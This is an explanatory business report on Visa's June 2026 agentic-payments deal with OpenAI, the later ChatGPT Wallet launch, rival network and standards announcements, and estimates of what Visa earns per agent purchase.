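# What Visa and OpenAI stand to gain from their June 2026 payments deal

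## What was announced in June 2026 and what had launched by December

On 10 June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that they would build Visa's payment network into OpenAI's products, so that AI agents could pay for things on a user's behalf. Visa runs the largest payment network outside China. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task for a user, such as finding and paying for a product. Companies in the field call it agentic commerce when an agent does some or all of the shopping and paying.

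OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, its payment feature for agents, on 13 November. The feature accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards. Visa was the only card network in the June announcement, but it was one of three by the time people could buy anything. An estimate of Visa's gain based on the announcement will therefore be higher than one based on the launched product.

### The parties to a card payment

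An ordinary card purchase involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuing bank, the payment processor and the payment network. The issuing bank gives the cardholder the card and approves or declines each payment. The processor, such as Stripe or Adyen, connects the merchant to the card system and collects its card payments. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes messages between the cardholder's side and the merchant's side and sets the rules for its cards. Visa and Mastercard don't lend to cardholders; a bank issues each "Visa card" under Visa's rules.

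Suppose someone buys $120 headphones on a shop's website. She types in her card number, the expiry date and the security code. The shop's processor sends these to Visa along with the amount. Visa identifies the bank that issued the card from the leading digits of the number and forwards the request there. The bank checks that the account can cover $120 and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud, then sends an approval or a refusal back along the same route. This process, called authorisation, takes a second or two. No money has moved yet. Over the next day or two the bank pays through the network, and the shop receives its $120 minus fees.

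Those fees go to several companies. The issuing bank usually gets the largest part, called interchange. Visa's part, the network fee, is much smaller on any one purchase, so its income depends on handling a very large number of purchases. In an article from its editorial team, Visa (2026) said it handles more than 300 billion transactions a year. If the buyer disputes the charge and wins, she gets her money back from the merchant through a chargeback.

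American Express runs a card network and, unlike Visa, also issues most of its US cards itself, so it can decide alone on matters that Visa has to settle with many banks.

This arrangement assumes that a person is typing, which causes problems when an agent does the shopping. If the user gives the agent her real card number, the agent and every site where it shops will have it. The bank sees a request that may look like the work of a fraudster's bot, and it cannot tell whether its customer wanted the headphones. Visa listed similar open questions: whether the consumer authorised the specific transaction, whether the agent is trusted and keeping within its approved limits, and whether the issuing bank can approve with confidence in real time.

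### Payment tokens

The card industry protects card numbers by replacing them with substitute numbers called payment tokens. The card network creates each token and records which card it stands for. A merchant handles the token like any other card number and sends it to the processor, which passes it to the network. The network then looks up the real card and asks the issuing bank for approval. Apple Pay and other phone wallets already work this way, so most banks and processors have years of experience with tokens.

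The network can also tie a token's substitute number to one phone or one shop and refuse it anywhere else, so a stolen token is of little use. For the OpenAI deal, Visa described tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases". A token made for a user's ChatGPT agent should then fail if another program tries to spend with it, and the bank can see that an agent started the payment and which agent it was.

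Each card network issues tokens only for its own cards, so an AI company that wants to serve every user needs an arrangement with each network. This gives Visa a secure place in almost any agent wallet, since so many people carry its cards. It also gives OpenAI a strong reason to sign with Visa's rivals.

### What Visa and OpenAI announced

Visa announced the deal at the Visa Payments Forum, its event in San Francisco. In its press release, Visa (2026) called the deal a strategic collaboration and part of Visa Intelligent Commerce, its set of tools and rules for payments started by AI agents. OpenAI would integrate Visa's payment capabilities into its products, and developers and merchants would get a simpler way to accept Visa payments from agents.

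According to Visa's longer article, the company supplies its global network, payment tokens, authorisation, agent identification and fraud monitoring. Visa provides much of this for any card payment. The additions are agent identification, which lets a merchant or bank tell a known shopping agent from an anonymous bot, and tokens tied to a particular agent. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reports that Visa would also handle chargebacks and refunds. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* interpreted this as OpenAI handing over the work it had struggled with in Instant Checkout, its first purchase feature, which it withdrew or scaled back in March 2026.

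Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI would provide the technology for agents to interact, make decisions and initiate purchases through ChatGPT. Quartz similarly reported that OpenAI would be responsible for agents that browse, weigh the options and carry out the purchase, and that users would connect their Visa cards to ChatGPT. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer asking ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. The chatbot would find a pair for sale and buy it.

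The user would set limits in advance, and the Visa release mentions spending limits, merchant categories and required approvals. For example, a parent might allow an agent $200 a month for groceries and require it to ask before any single order above $60. Every merchant in the card system already has a category code, so a network can refuse a grocery token at an electronics shop without knowing what is in the basket. Visa's longer article says the company would enforce the user's limits itself and monitor for fraud. If an agent misunderstood its instructions or a malicious website tricked it, Visa would then block any purchase that exceeded the limits, independently of OpenAI's software. The protection depends on how tight the limits are, and a spending cap wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong headphones if they were the same price as the right ones.

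The two companies also said they would explore uses beyond shopping, including in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents often need paid services, such as more computing power or access to another company's software, and at present a person usually has to open the account and enter a card. Axios reported that Codex agents could eventually buy these services themselves within limits set by the user. For businesses more generally, Visa mentioned procurement, invoicing, payment, and matching payments to invoices. It also raised the possibility of cardholder benefits and credit products for consumers and small businesses.

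These business uses could matter a good deal to Visa, because companies pay many of their suppliers by bank transfer, and Visa gains a new payment whenever one moves from a transfer to a card. It gains none when a consumer lets an agent buy headphones with the Visa card she would have used anyway. But the announcement is most tentative about business payments. The companies "will explore" the Codex uses, and future applications "may include" the credit products.

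### What they did not disclose

Visa and OpenAI did not disclose the deal's financial terms or give details of the fees that merchants or customers would pay, Ortutay and Sweet reported. Visa may be paying OpenAI for a place in ChatGPT, OpenAI may be paying Visa for tokens and fraud checks, or each may be bearing its own costs. It is also not known whether the issuing banks share any of their interchange with OpenAI. Any figure for what either company earns from the deal is therefore an outsider's estimate, based on ordinary card fees and a guess about volume.

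Neither of Visa's two texts mentions exclusivity, and Visa evidently gave OpenAI little or none. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Axios that the integration would serve OpenAI "and then over time other platforms". OpenAI made no comparable remark about other networks in June. If it did promise Visa exclusivity, the arrangement lasted five months at most.

The press release also gives no launch date or list of countries or banks, and news reports differed on how far along the work was. Ortutay and Sweet of the Associated Press wrote that Visa said it "has embedded" its payment network inside ChatGPT. A reader could fairly have concluded that ChatGPT was ready to make purchases that week. Schisgall's Dow Jones report, *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*, said that Visa "will provide" secure payment services. Axios reported that the two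 companies did not yet know exactly what the feature would look like for users. Birwadker guessed that it might resemble Apple Pay or Shop Pay, the saved-card checkout that many online shops offer.

Axios's account is more convincing. Visa's release is almost entirely in the future tense, and companies with a finished product can normally describe it. Engineers may well have connected some systems by June, which would make "has embedded" true in a narrow sense, but the companies announced only an agreement and a plan on 10 June.

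### ChatGPT Wallet

The product came on 13 November, in a launch that OpenAI shared with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. ChatGPT Wallet works first in dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, which the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describes as always on. The accounts by Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) agree on how a purchase runs:

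1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. The user's dot finds a product and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
4. The user approves with a security check such as a fingerprint or a face scan, and this creates a record of the purchase that she authorised.
5. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
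6. The dot pays the merchant with the token, and the charge lands on the real card behind it.

The fourth step addresses the question that had worried the banks. A dot can fill a basket and reach the checkout, but it can't approve its own purchase because it can't pass a fingerprint or face check. If a customer later says she never agreed to the order, there is a record of what she saw and when she approved it. Whether that record settles a dispute depends on the card rules, but it at least gives the bank better evidence than the agent's own account.

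Because of the fifth step, OpenAI can hope to reach merchants it has no agreement with. The token has a card number, security code and expiry date, which are what a web checkout asks for, so it works like any other card in the merchant's payment form. Pogorelec confirms that the tokens work with existing checkout flows, though she adds that a merchant's fraud filters may still reject the purchase, and some merchants deliberately block agents. The sale remains between the merchant and the customer. According to Newsroom America, merchants keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, and cardholders keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes. OpenAI takes no commission for now, according to CNBC reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

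*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reported on launch day that Pro subscribers can use US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express cards. The steps are the same for all three. The wallet's Visa support presumably came from the June collaboration, but the wallet carries OpenAI's name and users choose which card to use. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetisation and payments at OpenAI, spoke to CNBC of "our network partners", in the plural.

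OpenAI is also working with the payment processors Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, and with Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, which screen online orders for fraud. By November it had spread the work between the agent and the merchant across at least ten companies, although in June it had looked as though Visa would handle nearly all of it. Several of these companies, particularly Stripe and Adyen, have direct relationships with merchants that Visa mostly lacks.

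The wallet also gave users fewer controls than the June plan. Visa had promised spending limits, merchant categories and approvals, but the wallet launched with only one control, a requirement that the user approve every purchase. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, once they have set a spending limit, a category of goods or a time period, which are roughly the controls Visa promised in June.

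Forestell had predicted a slow start. He told Ortutay and Sweet that in most early transactions the agent would notify the user and wait for approval. After a thousand approvals, he suggested, the agent might ask whether it could stop checking. OpenAI's launch version is stricter than he predicted because it requires approval for every purchase. An agent that must wait for a fingerprint saves the user some searching and typing, but it can't restock the kitchen on its own. This matters quite a lot for payment volume, because agents might add spending that wouldn't otherwise happen on a card by making purchases of that sort.

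### Who could use it by early December

At launch, the wallet was open only to people in the United States aged 18 or over who paid for ChatGPT Pro and held an eligible US-issued card. Pro costs more than Plus, and most of the 1.2 billion weekly users have neither subscription. OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real use, according to Constantin. In the summary line of its launch page, OpenAI also lists ChatGPT Work and Codex as places where agents can make purchases. It has evidently kept the June idea of a coding agent that pays for what it uses, but the announced rollout began only with dots.

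The first expansion came within three weeks. In a release dated 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried two days later, American Express said that more of its cardholders were getting the wallet as OpenAI widened access. According to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026), Plus subscribers in the United States can now use it if they are 18 or over and already have access to dots. They need a US consumer or small-business card issued by American Express itself, not by another bank on its network. Users still check the final basket and confirm each purchase.

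It is unclear whether Plus subscribers can also pay with Visa cards. American Express presented its news as part of a wider opening by OpenAI, which would suggest that other cards were included or soon would be, and it had no reason to mention competitors' cards in its own release. But American Express is both the network and the bank for the cards in question, so it could have agreed to the extension faster than Visa, whose cards come from many separate banks. Six months after Visa announced its deal with OpenAI, American Express was the only network known to have reached Plus subscribers.

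## The other agent-payment deals of June 2026

Mastercard launched a payment service for AI agents on 10 June, the same day that Visa announced its deal with OpenAI. Six days later the payment processor Adyen released software that connects merchants to AI shopping platforms. UCP's industry briefing *Agentic payments* (2026) called June the month "the rails fell into line", grouping these three announcements with Google's donation of a payment standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

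Only Visa's deal with OpenAI was clearly an agreement between a payment network and a chatbot maker. Two of the other June announcements were product launches, and one was a live test. The standard was donated in April.

| Date (2026) | Companies | Announcement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Worldline, ING, Mastercard | A live agent payment in the Netherlands | Product test |
| 10 June | Visa, OpenAI | Visa payments in OpenAI's products | Network and chatbot maker |
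| 10 June | Mastercard and more than 30 backers | Agent Pay for Machines | Product launch |
| 16 June | Adyen, with both card networks among its partners | Adyen Agentic | Product launch |
| 28 April, often counted with June | Google, Mastercard, FIDO Alliance | Donation of AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Technical standard |

The processor Worldline and the Dutch bank ING announced their test with Mastercard at Money 20/20, a payments conference. In the test, an ING cardholder paid a merchant in the Netherlands through an AI agent. Mastercard (2026) described this as Europe's first such payment to run end to end on live systems. The agent worked on the merchant's side, and no chatbot maker took part.

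Adyen also launched a real product, Adyen Agentic, though at launch it was open only to a limited number of large merchants operating in the United States. A retailer selling through several AI platforms has to format its product data and connect its checkout differently for each one. Adyen (2026) offers to do this translation once for all of them. One part of the product distributes the retailer's prices and stock levels, another links the agent's basket to the retailer's tax and delivery systems, and a third handles payment and fraud checks. The partners were American Express, Mastercard, Visa and the software company Salesforce. Adyen's release also quotes Rubail Birwadker, who had spoken for Visa about the OpenAI deal the week before.

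The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the donated standard on 28 April, not on 26 May, the date given in the UCP briefing. The error may come from an article explaining the standard that Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, published in late May. The briefing's "four announcements in three weeks" therefore took seven weeks.

American Express, PayPal, Stripe, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity do not appear to have announced any agreement between a payment network and a chatbot maker in June. American Express had published the first specifications of its developer kit for agent payments on 14 April, according to its *The next generation of commerce*. The kit was not yet part of a live product in June, since Apetrei reported that its first integration was ChatGPT Wallet in November.

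Meta is the one doubtful case. Its Business Agent for WhatsApp, which Finimize's *Meta Wants Its AI Business Agent To Do The Busywork* (2026) covered on 3 June, helps companies book appointments and close sales, but no payment company seems to have been part of the launch. Later that month, Meta announced shopping features at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, including single-use virtual cards, according to Particle.news' *Meta Rolls Out AI Ad and Commerce Tools*. Virtual cards need a card network, so there may be a second agreement behind them. Any such agreement concerned shopping inside Meta's apps. The payment features had not yet launched.

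### How Agent Pay for Machines differs from the Visa deal

The Visa deal is about a person's agent buying from a shop. Mastercard built Agent Pay for Machines for software that buys from other software, often in very small amounts. In its press release, Mastercard (2026) mentions payments of "only fractions of a cent".

Ordinary card payments don't work at that size. Suppose an agent planning deliveries needs a traffic report for one road, which a data company would sell for a fifth of a cent. If the company's processor charges a fixed 30 cents per card payment, the fee is 150 times the price. Data companies therefore tend to sell subscriptions or prepaid credit, which require a person to open an account. If the company had a practical way to collect such small payments, it could sell single reports to any agent.

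Mastercard describes four functions. It gives each agent a credential so that sellers can recognise it. The agent's owner sets spending limits and other rules, which software enforces. The agent can then buy from any verified seller as often as it needs to. Mastercard guarantees payment to the seller and settles through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The release gives no prices, although whether sales this small are worth making would depend largely on what Mastercard charges per payment.

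Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, adds that Mastercard uses blockchains, initially including Polygon, Solana and Base, to record what owners allow their agents to do. A blockchain is a shared record that no single company controls, so a seller can check an agent's permissions without needing access to a private Mastercard database.

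Small payments also bring in little money. An agent would have to buy 60,000 of those traffic reports to spend as much as a shopper buying one pair of $120 headphones. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, told Weiss that he did not expect the service to be "a huge revenue driver" in the next year, though he thought it could open a meaningful market within five years. He was more confident that a good share of online shopping would go through chatbots, the market that Visa's deal with OpenAI addresses.

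The two services also overlap. In Mastercard's main example, a florist asks an agent to set up a website, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting and images within a budget. Most of those purchases cost several dollars or more, and people already make them by card. Axios reported that the Visa deal may eventually cover similar purchases by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A small business that hands such jobs to an agent could plausibly use either network.

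Mastercard's list of "participants and supporters" has 32 names, including its own Merchant Cloud business. Roughly half come from cryptocurrency and stablecoins, among them Coinbase, Ripple's developer arm and the Solana Foundation. Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, the processors that later worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet, are also on the list. The closest to a chatbot maker is Lovable, whose AI builds apps from written descriptions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are missing. Mastercard had many partners that could help agents pay, but none with anything like ChatGPT's audience. Being on the list also doesn't commit a company to much. Mastercard described the partners' work as testing the main uses and agreeing on common rules, and Adyen's head of agentic commerce said in the same release that machine payments "are still in their early stages".

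### The competing technical standards

Several groups have published standards for agent payments, and news reports tend to present them all as rivals. Many of them do different jobs.

OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which sets out how an agent and a merchant's systems exchange the basket, delivery details and payment at checkout. OpenAI used it for Instant Checkout, and Stripe used it in March 2026 for purchases inside Facebook advertisements, according to Shopifreaks' *Stripe powers one-click checkout inside Facebook ads using saved Meta wallet credentials* (2026). The protocol's direct competitor is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with other companies.

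Google's AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) standard uses signed digital records called mandates to prove that the user gave permission. For example, a user who wants two concert tickets for at most $150 first signs an open mandate stating the goal and the limits. When the agent has found the tickets, a closed mandate ties her authorisation to that exact basket. One mandate covers what she is buying, and another covers the amount and the means of payment. On the day of the donation, Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced a new version that covers purchases with no human present, so an agent could buy the tickets the moment they went on sale. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns the user's authorisation into evidence that banks, networks and merchants can each check for themselves.

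For payments between machines, the main standards are x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain project Tempo. With x402, a website answers an agent's request with a "payment required" message and a price. The agent pays, usually in stablecoins, and sends the request again with proof of payment. The two standards compete for the same transactions, but Mastercard seems willing to work with both. In quotes accompanying Mastercard's June release, Coinbase talks about combining payment networks with x402, and Tempo talks about making Mastercard's service compatible with the Machine Payments Protocol.

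Other companies hedge in the same way. Adyen has endorsed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol and AP2. At the FIDO Alliance, best known for the passkeys that replace passwords, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent further. OpenAI, Google and the pharmacy company CVS Health co-chair a sister group on how agents prove who they are acting for. Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Adds Tools to Ease Agentic Commerce for Merchants* (2026) reported that in September, Mastercard, Visa and Ant International, the company behind the mobile-payment service Alipay+, started a common framework for identifying agents. Each had already launched its own protocol. The framework would link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business.

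This limits what Visa can gain from technology alone. If every network accepts the same proof that an agent is genuine and has permission, Visa will have to compete for agent payments using other strengths, such as the number of cards and merchants it already has.

### Agreements before and after June

PayPal signed with OpenAI before Visa did, on 28 October 2025, in a deal to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT. PayPal's shares, which had fallen almost 18% that year, rose 9.3% in early trading on the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025). PayPal would also process card payments for Instant Checkout, according to the announcement in FF News, so it stood to handle some purchases by people who never used its wallet.

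On 20 January 2026, Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* reported that Mastercard was integrating Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by AI agents, into Instant Checkout and Microsoft's Copilot Checkout. Mastercard therefore had an arrangement with OpenAI almost five months before Visa announced its own, but it had little time to profit because OpenAI withdrew or scaled back Instant Checkout in March. PayPal's deal depended on the same feature, and investors had added 9.3% to PayPal's value for a place in a checkout that lasted about six months. This is a reason to be careful with any estimate that treats an OpenAI announcement as future sales.

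PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported on 2 November that Michael Miebach, Mastercard's chief executive, had disclosed a broad partnership with OpenAI that includes Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" it. ChatGPT Wallet launched eleven days later with three card networks.

Other AI companies have also collected several payment partners:

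- **Perplexity** agreed in May 2025 to let users of its AI search engine pay through PayPal or Venmo inside the chat, as Invezz's *Perplexity and PayPal team up to power AI driven purchases* (2025) reported.
- **Google** signed with Stripe in April 2026, so that merchants could sell inside the Gemini app and Google's AI search. Stripe (2026) noted that it already had similar partnerships with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.
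- **Meta** launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 with Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. Where a merchant doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase that the user has approved. Meta added PayPal two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026).

The Stripe deals matter for Visa because people generally keep ordinary bank cards in Link, and many of those are Visa cards. When Muse buys something through Link with a Visa card, Visa can earn its network fee without any agreement with Meta. Visa would also have received some payments from ChatGPT's users through Stripe or PayPal without the OpenAI deal, so those payments shouldn't be counted as a gain from it.

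Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen instead to help retailers build their own shopping agents. Visa had announced a collaboration with it in 2025, and on 2 September 2026 Anthropic released a "blueprint", free code for building these agents on Claude. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* names Visa and Mastercard among the partners that will help merchants use the blueprint. A week later Mastercard (2026) said that it would offer the blueprint through its own merchant service. The agent fills a basket on the retailer's site and hands over to the retailer's checkout, so Claude does not pay for anything itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* pointed out that no transaction goes through Anthropic. American Express also has an arrangement with Anthropic, but it covers only finding restaurants on Resy, American Express's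 booking service, according to EMARKETER's *Amex brings Resy to Anthropic’s Claude for easy discoverability*.

September 2026 was arguably busier than June for agreements between payment companies and AI companies. Meta's arrangements with Stripe and PayPal, and Anthropic's work with Visa and Mastercard, all became public within three weeks. June stands out mainly because Visa's network and ChatGPT's audience are so large.

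### Why the announcements came so close together

Conferences explain part of the timing, since companies often save up news for them. Visa announced the OpenAI deal at its Payments Forum, and Worldline and ING made their announcement at Money 20/20. Stripe announced 288 products and features, including the Google deal, at its annual conference on 29 April, one day after the FIDO Alliance's announcement.

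Competition between standards is also well documented. Weiss lists Coinbase, Stripe with Tempo, and Google as companies that had launched standards or networks for AI payments over the previous year. Mastercard had good reason to offer something for machine payments before developers settled on a method that bypassed the card networks. But it had the same reason in May and would still have had it in July, so competition explains the number of deals that year better than it explains why several came in the same week.

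Nobody has documented why Mastercard chose the day of Visa's forum. It may have wanted to draw some attention away from Visa, whose event was presumably scheduled well in advance. Weiss's exclusive interview appeared at 8 a.m. New York time, early enough to get ahead of news from San Francisco. But Mastercard can hardly have put the product together in response to the OpenAI deal, since it had lined up more than 30 companies and collected statements from nearly all of them. At most it picked the date with Visa in mind, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

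When so many companies are making announcements, some are likely to coincide by chance. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all launched agent programmes in April 2025, which Invezz called "a coordinated industry shift" without giving evidence of coordination. The clearest case of linked timing is from October 2025, when Mastercard (2025) announced that Agent Pay would work in PayPal's wallet and PayPal announced its deal with OpenAI the next day. PayPal was a party to both agreements and could plan the announcements together. Visa's and Mastercard's announcements of 10 June had no such company in common.

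## The case that Visa gains most

Visa's executives expect AI agents to help the company much as online shopping did. When asked about agents in October 2025, chief executive Ryan McInerney said that Visa had set the standards for the first wave of internet commerce and had been "a significant beneficiary", according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says Company Now a Payments ‘Hyperscaler’*. In July, on Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he told analysts that agentic commerce "will expand our addressable market and drive future growth for Visa".

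Online shopping helped Visa largely because people can't pay online with cash, one of the card's main competitors. Agents don't have that effect on purchases that people already make online, since most of these are already paid for by card in the United States. To bring Visa new consumer spending, agents would have to move purchases out of physical shops or replace bank transfers. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts consumer spending outside Russia and China at more than $40 trillion a year, over half of it still in cash, cheques, bank transfers and other non-card payments.

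### How Visa earns its money

Visa bills banks and processors, not shoppers, and these clients pass the cost on. It has four main kinds of revenue. It pays banks and other clients large incentives to keep issuing and using Visa cards, and subtracts these from its revenue to get net revenue. The figures for July to September 2026, the last quarter of Visa's financial year, come from 金融界's *Visa(V.US)Q4营收同比增长13%至121亿美元 跨境支付交易额增长14%* (2026).

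| Revenue | What it depends on | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service revenue | Dollar value of payments on Visa cards | $5.3 billion |
| Data processing | Number of transactions Visa handles | $6.2 billion |
| International | Payments between countries, currency conversion | $4.1 billion |
| Other | Consulting, marketing, licences and similar | $1.6 billion |
| Client incentives | Payments to banks and other clients | −$5.1 billion |
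| Net revenue | | $12.1 billion |

Visa spreads revenue from fraud scoring and other added services across several lines of its accounts, but it says these services brought in nearly $11 billion in the 2025 financial year, more than a quarter of its net revenue.

In the 2025 financial year, Visa's net revenue was $40.0 billion on $14.2 trillion of payments, or about 28 cents for every $100 spent. It processed 257.5 billion transactions, so its revenue was about 15.5 cents on each. In the 2026 financial year, net revenue rose to $45.9 billion on 281.3 billion transactions, or 16.3 cents each. With the reported 9% growth, payments volume for 2026 would be about $15.5 trillion, and revenue would be roughly 30 cents per $100. The last figure is an estimate because the growth rate leaves out currency movements.

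Visa's revenue grew by 15% while volume and transactions both grew by 9%. Visa is earning more from each payment, partly by selling more related services. This helps explain its interest in agents, since an agent purchase raises questions about identity and permission that an ordinary one doesn't, and Visa can charge for answering them.

### What Visa would earn on the headphones

Forestell's example of a ChatGPT purchase was a pair of headphones for under $150. Suppose they cost the full $150 and the shopper buys them from a US shop with a US credit card.

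A reasonable estimate of Visa's revenue from this $150 purchase is 25 cents, based on the two kinds of revenue that apply. Service revenue is about 13 cents per $100, given quarterly volume of a little over $4 trillion, so it would be about 20 cents here. Data processing adds about 8 cents, for a total of 28 cents. Visa would keep about 20 cents of that if it paid out the usual 30% in incentives. Visa's average yields fit this purchase less well. The average of 30 cents per $100 would give 45 cents, but it includes the extra fees on foreign payments. The average of 16 cents per transaction is too low because most card purchases are much smaller than $150.

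The rest of the split is based on the assumptions that the shop pays its processor 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common list price for small American online shops, and that interchange is 2%.

| Recipient | Estimated share of $150 |
|---|---|
| Shop | $145.35 |
| Issuing bank | $3.00 |
| Payment processor | $1.40 |
| Visa | $0.25 |

These are rough figures. A large retailer would negotiate a lower fee, and interchange on a debit card is usually much lower. Some of Visa's 25 cents would come from the issuing bank rather than from the shop's fee. But the proportions wouldn't change much for a credit card, where the bank receives about twelve times as much as Visa.

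If the agent finds a better price at a foreign shop, Visa earns more because it charges extra for cross-border payments. International revenue makes up almost a quarter of Visa's revenue before incentives. An agent that compares prices might routinely buy from unfamiliar foreign sites where a person may hesitate. These purchases could be one of Visa's better sources of extra revenue, though customs charges and slow deliveries would still put many shoppers off.

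### A new place to pay by card

The simplest argument for the deal is that ChatGPT gives people another place to use their Visa cards. McInerney said in January 2026 that "the core of our consumer payments business is the Visa credential", according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Soar as Payments Hyperscaler Eyes Agentic Commerce*. A credential is a card or account number that people can use to make Visa payments. Visa had 5.2 billion of them by October, and they are worth more to Visa when people can use them in more places.

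To raise its revenue by 1%, Visa would need about 1% more volume at its usual yield, or $155 billion a year. That is about $130 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Reaching this is harder than it sounds, because the whole amount has to be spending that would otherwise not have gone on a Visa card. Mastercard and American Express will also take part of whatever new spending the wallet creates.

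Visa's evidence for the size of the opportunity mostly concerns influence and trust. Birwadker told Axios that what users learn from AI models influences more than one in five transactions. But those shoppers already pay somehow, and Visa earns nothing extra when a chatbot only helps them choose what to buy.

In September Visa (2026) published a survey in which 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% said they would trust Visa to handle purchases by agents. Visa has an interest in that result, and people may answer a question about a familiar brand more favorably than one about a technology. Still, the gap suggests why OpenAI would want Visa's name beside the payment button. If the name persuades more people to let agents buy for them, OpenAI benefits directly, but Visa benefits only when the agents' purchases are additional.

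The evidence that tokens create some additional sales is stronger. Banks approve more online payments when a token replaces the card number, and Visa says the improvement was nearly 5%, worth more than $110 billion in extra sales in 2024. At 28 cents per $100, those sales would have brought Visa about $310 million, less than 1% of a year's revenue. The gain was probably smaller, because some shoppers whose payment fails try again with another Visa card.

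Agent purchases could benefit more than ordinary ones, because a bank is more likely to mistake an agent for a fraudster's bot. In a separate release on the day of the OpenAI deal, Visa (2026) said its tokens would carry more data about the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is paying. It would also give banks a signal of how far to trust each token, based on how the user set it up and how it has been used since. But token use was growing without ChatGPT, from just over half of Visa's online transactions in 2025 to nearly 60% by July 2026.

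OpenAI is also only one of Visa's routes into AI shopping. McInerney said in July that Visa was enabling new ways to pay with tokens across Facebook and Instagram through a partnership with Meta. That partnership may be behind the virtual cards that Meta announced at Cannes. By October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners with connections in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). ChatGPT probably has the largest audience of these partners, but Visa would still have had a way into AI shopping without it.

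### Paid services for agents and merchants

Visa can also sell services to the companies around a payment. It announced two for merchants in June:

- Agent Score, which Visa created with a company called New Generation, tests whether AI agents can find their way around a merchant's website, understand it and complete tasks there. Despite its name, it rates the shop and not the agent.
- The Agentic Directory lists agents and merchants that Visa has verified. A shop can check it before letting an unfamiliar agent buy, and an agent can check that a shop is genuine.

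A third product, Intelligent Commerce Connect, may be more valuable. Visa (2026) introduced it in April as a single connection through which merchants can accept purchases by agents, including those made with other networks' cards. It supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, as well as Visa's own Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa could therefore earn revenue on a Mastercard payment if the merchant or its processor used Visa's connection. This gives Visa some protection against losing revenue to the rivals with which it shares ChatGPT Wallet. But Visa competes for this work with Adyen and Stripe, which both already have close relationships with merchants.

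Revenue from added services rose 34% in April to June 2026, while Visa's total net revenue rose 14%. Agents can't have caused much of that growth, because so few were making payments yet. McInerney credited established products that help cardholders manage subscriptions and stop recurring payments. Visa also did a lot of marketing work for banks around the football World Cup, which isn't held every summer.

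Visa is investing further in this business and has agreed to buy BioCatch, which sells fraud intelligence, for $2.4 billion in cash. It expects to complete the purchase by the end of March 2027. BioCatch's tools would be useful for agent payments, but banks would want them anyway for ordinary scams.

It is hard to say how much of any future service revenue would be due to OpenAI. Merchants have reason to buy an agent-readiness test as soon as any popular agent starts shopping, whether it belongs to OpenAI, Google or Meta. The OpenAI deal probably brings that moment forward. It also gives Visa's sales staff a well-known example, which has some value but wouldn't appear separately in the accounts.

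### Coding agents and business invoices

The third claimed gain is new kinds of payment, which might bring Visa revenue it would not otherwise have had. Visa estimates that payments outside ordinary shopping, such as those between businesses or between individuals, offer a $200 trillion annual opportunity. Visa already handles about 40% of commercial card payments. Its commercial payments volume grew 13% in the quarter to June 2026, faster than its total volume.

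Visa has started with coding agents. At the June forum it demonstrated an early tool that lets an agent pay for digital services from the command line, the text window where developers type instructions to a computer. Forestell said Visa wanted "to make cards the best way to pay in the Command Line".

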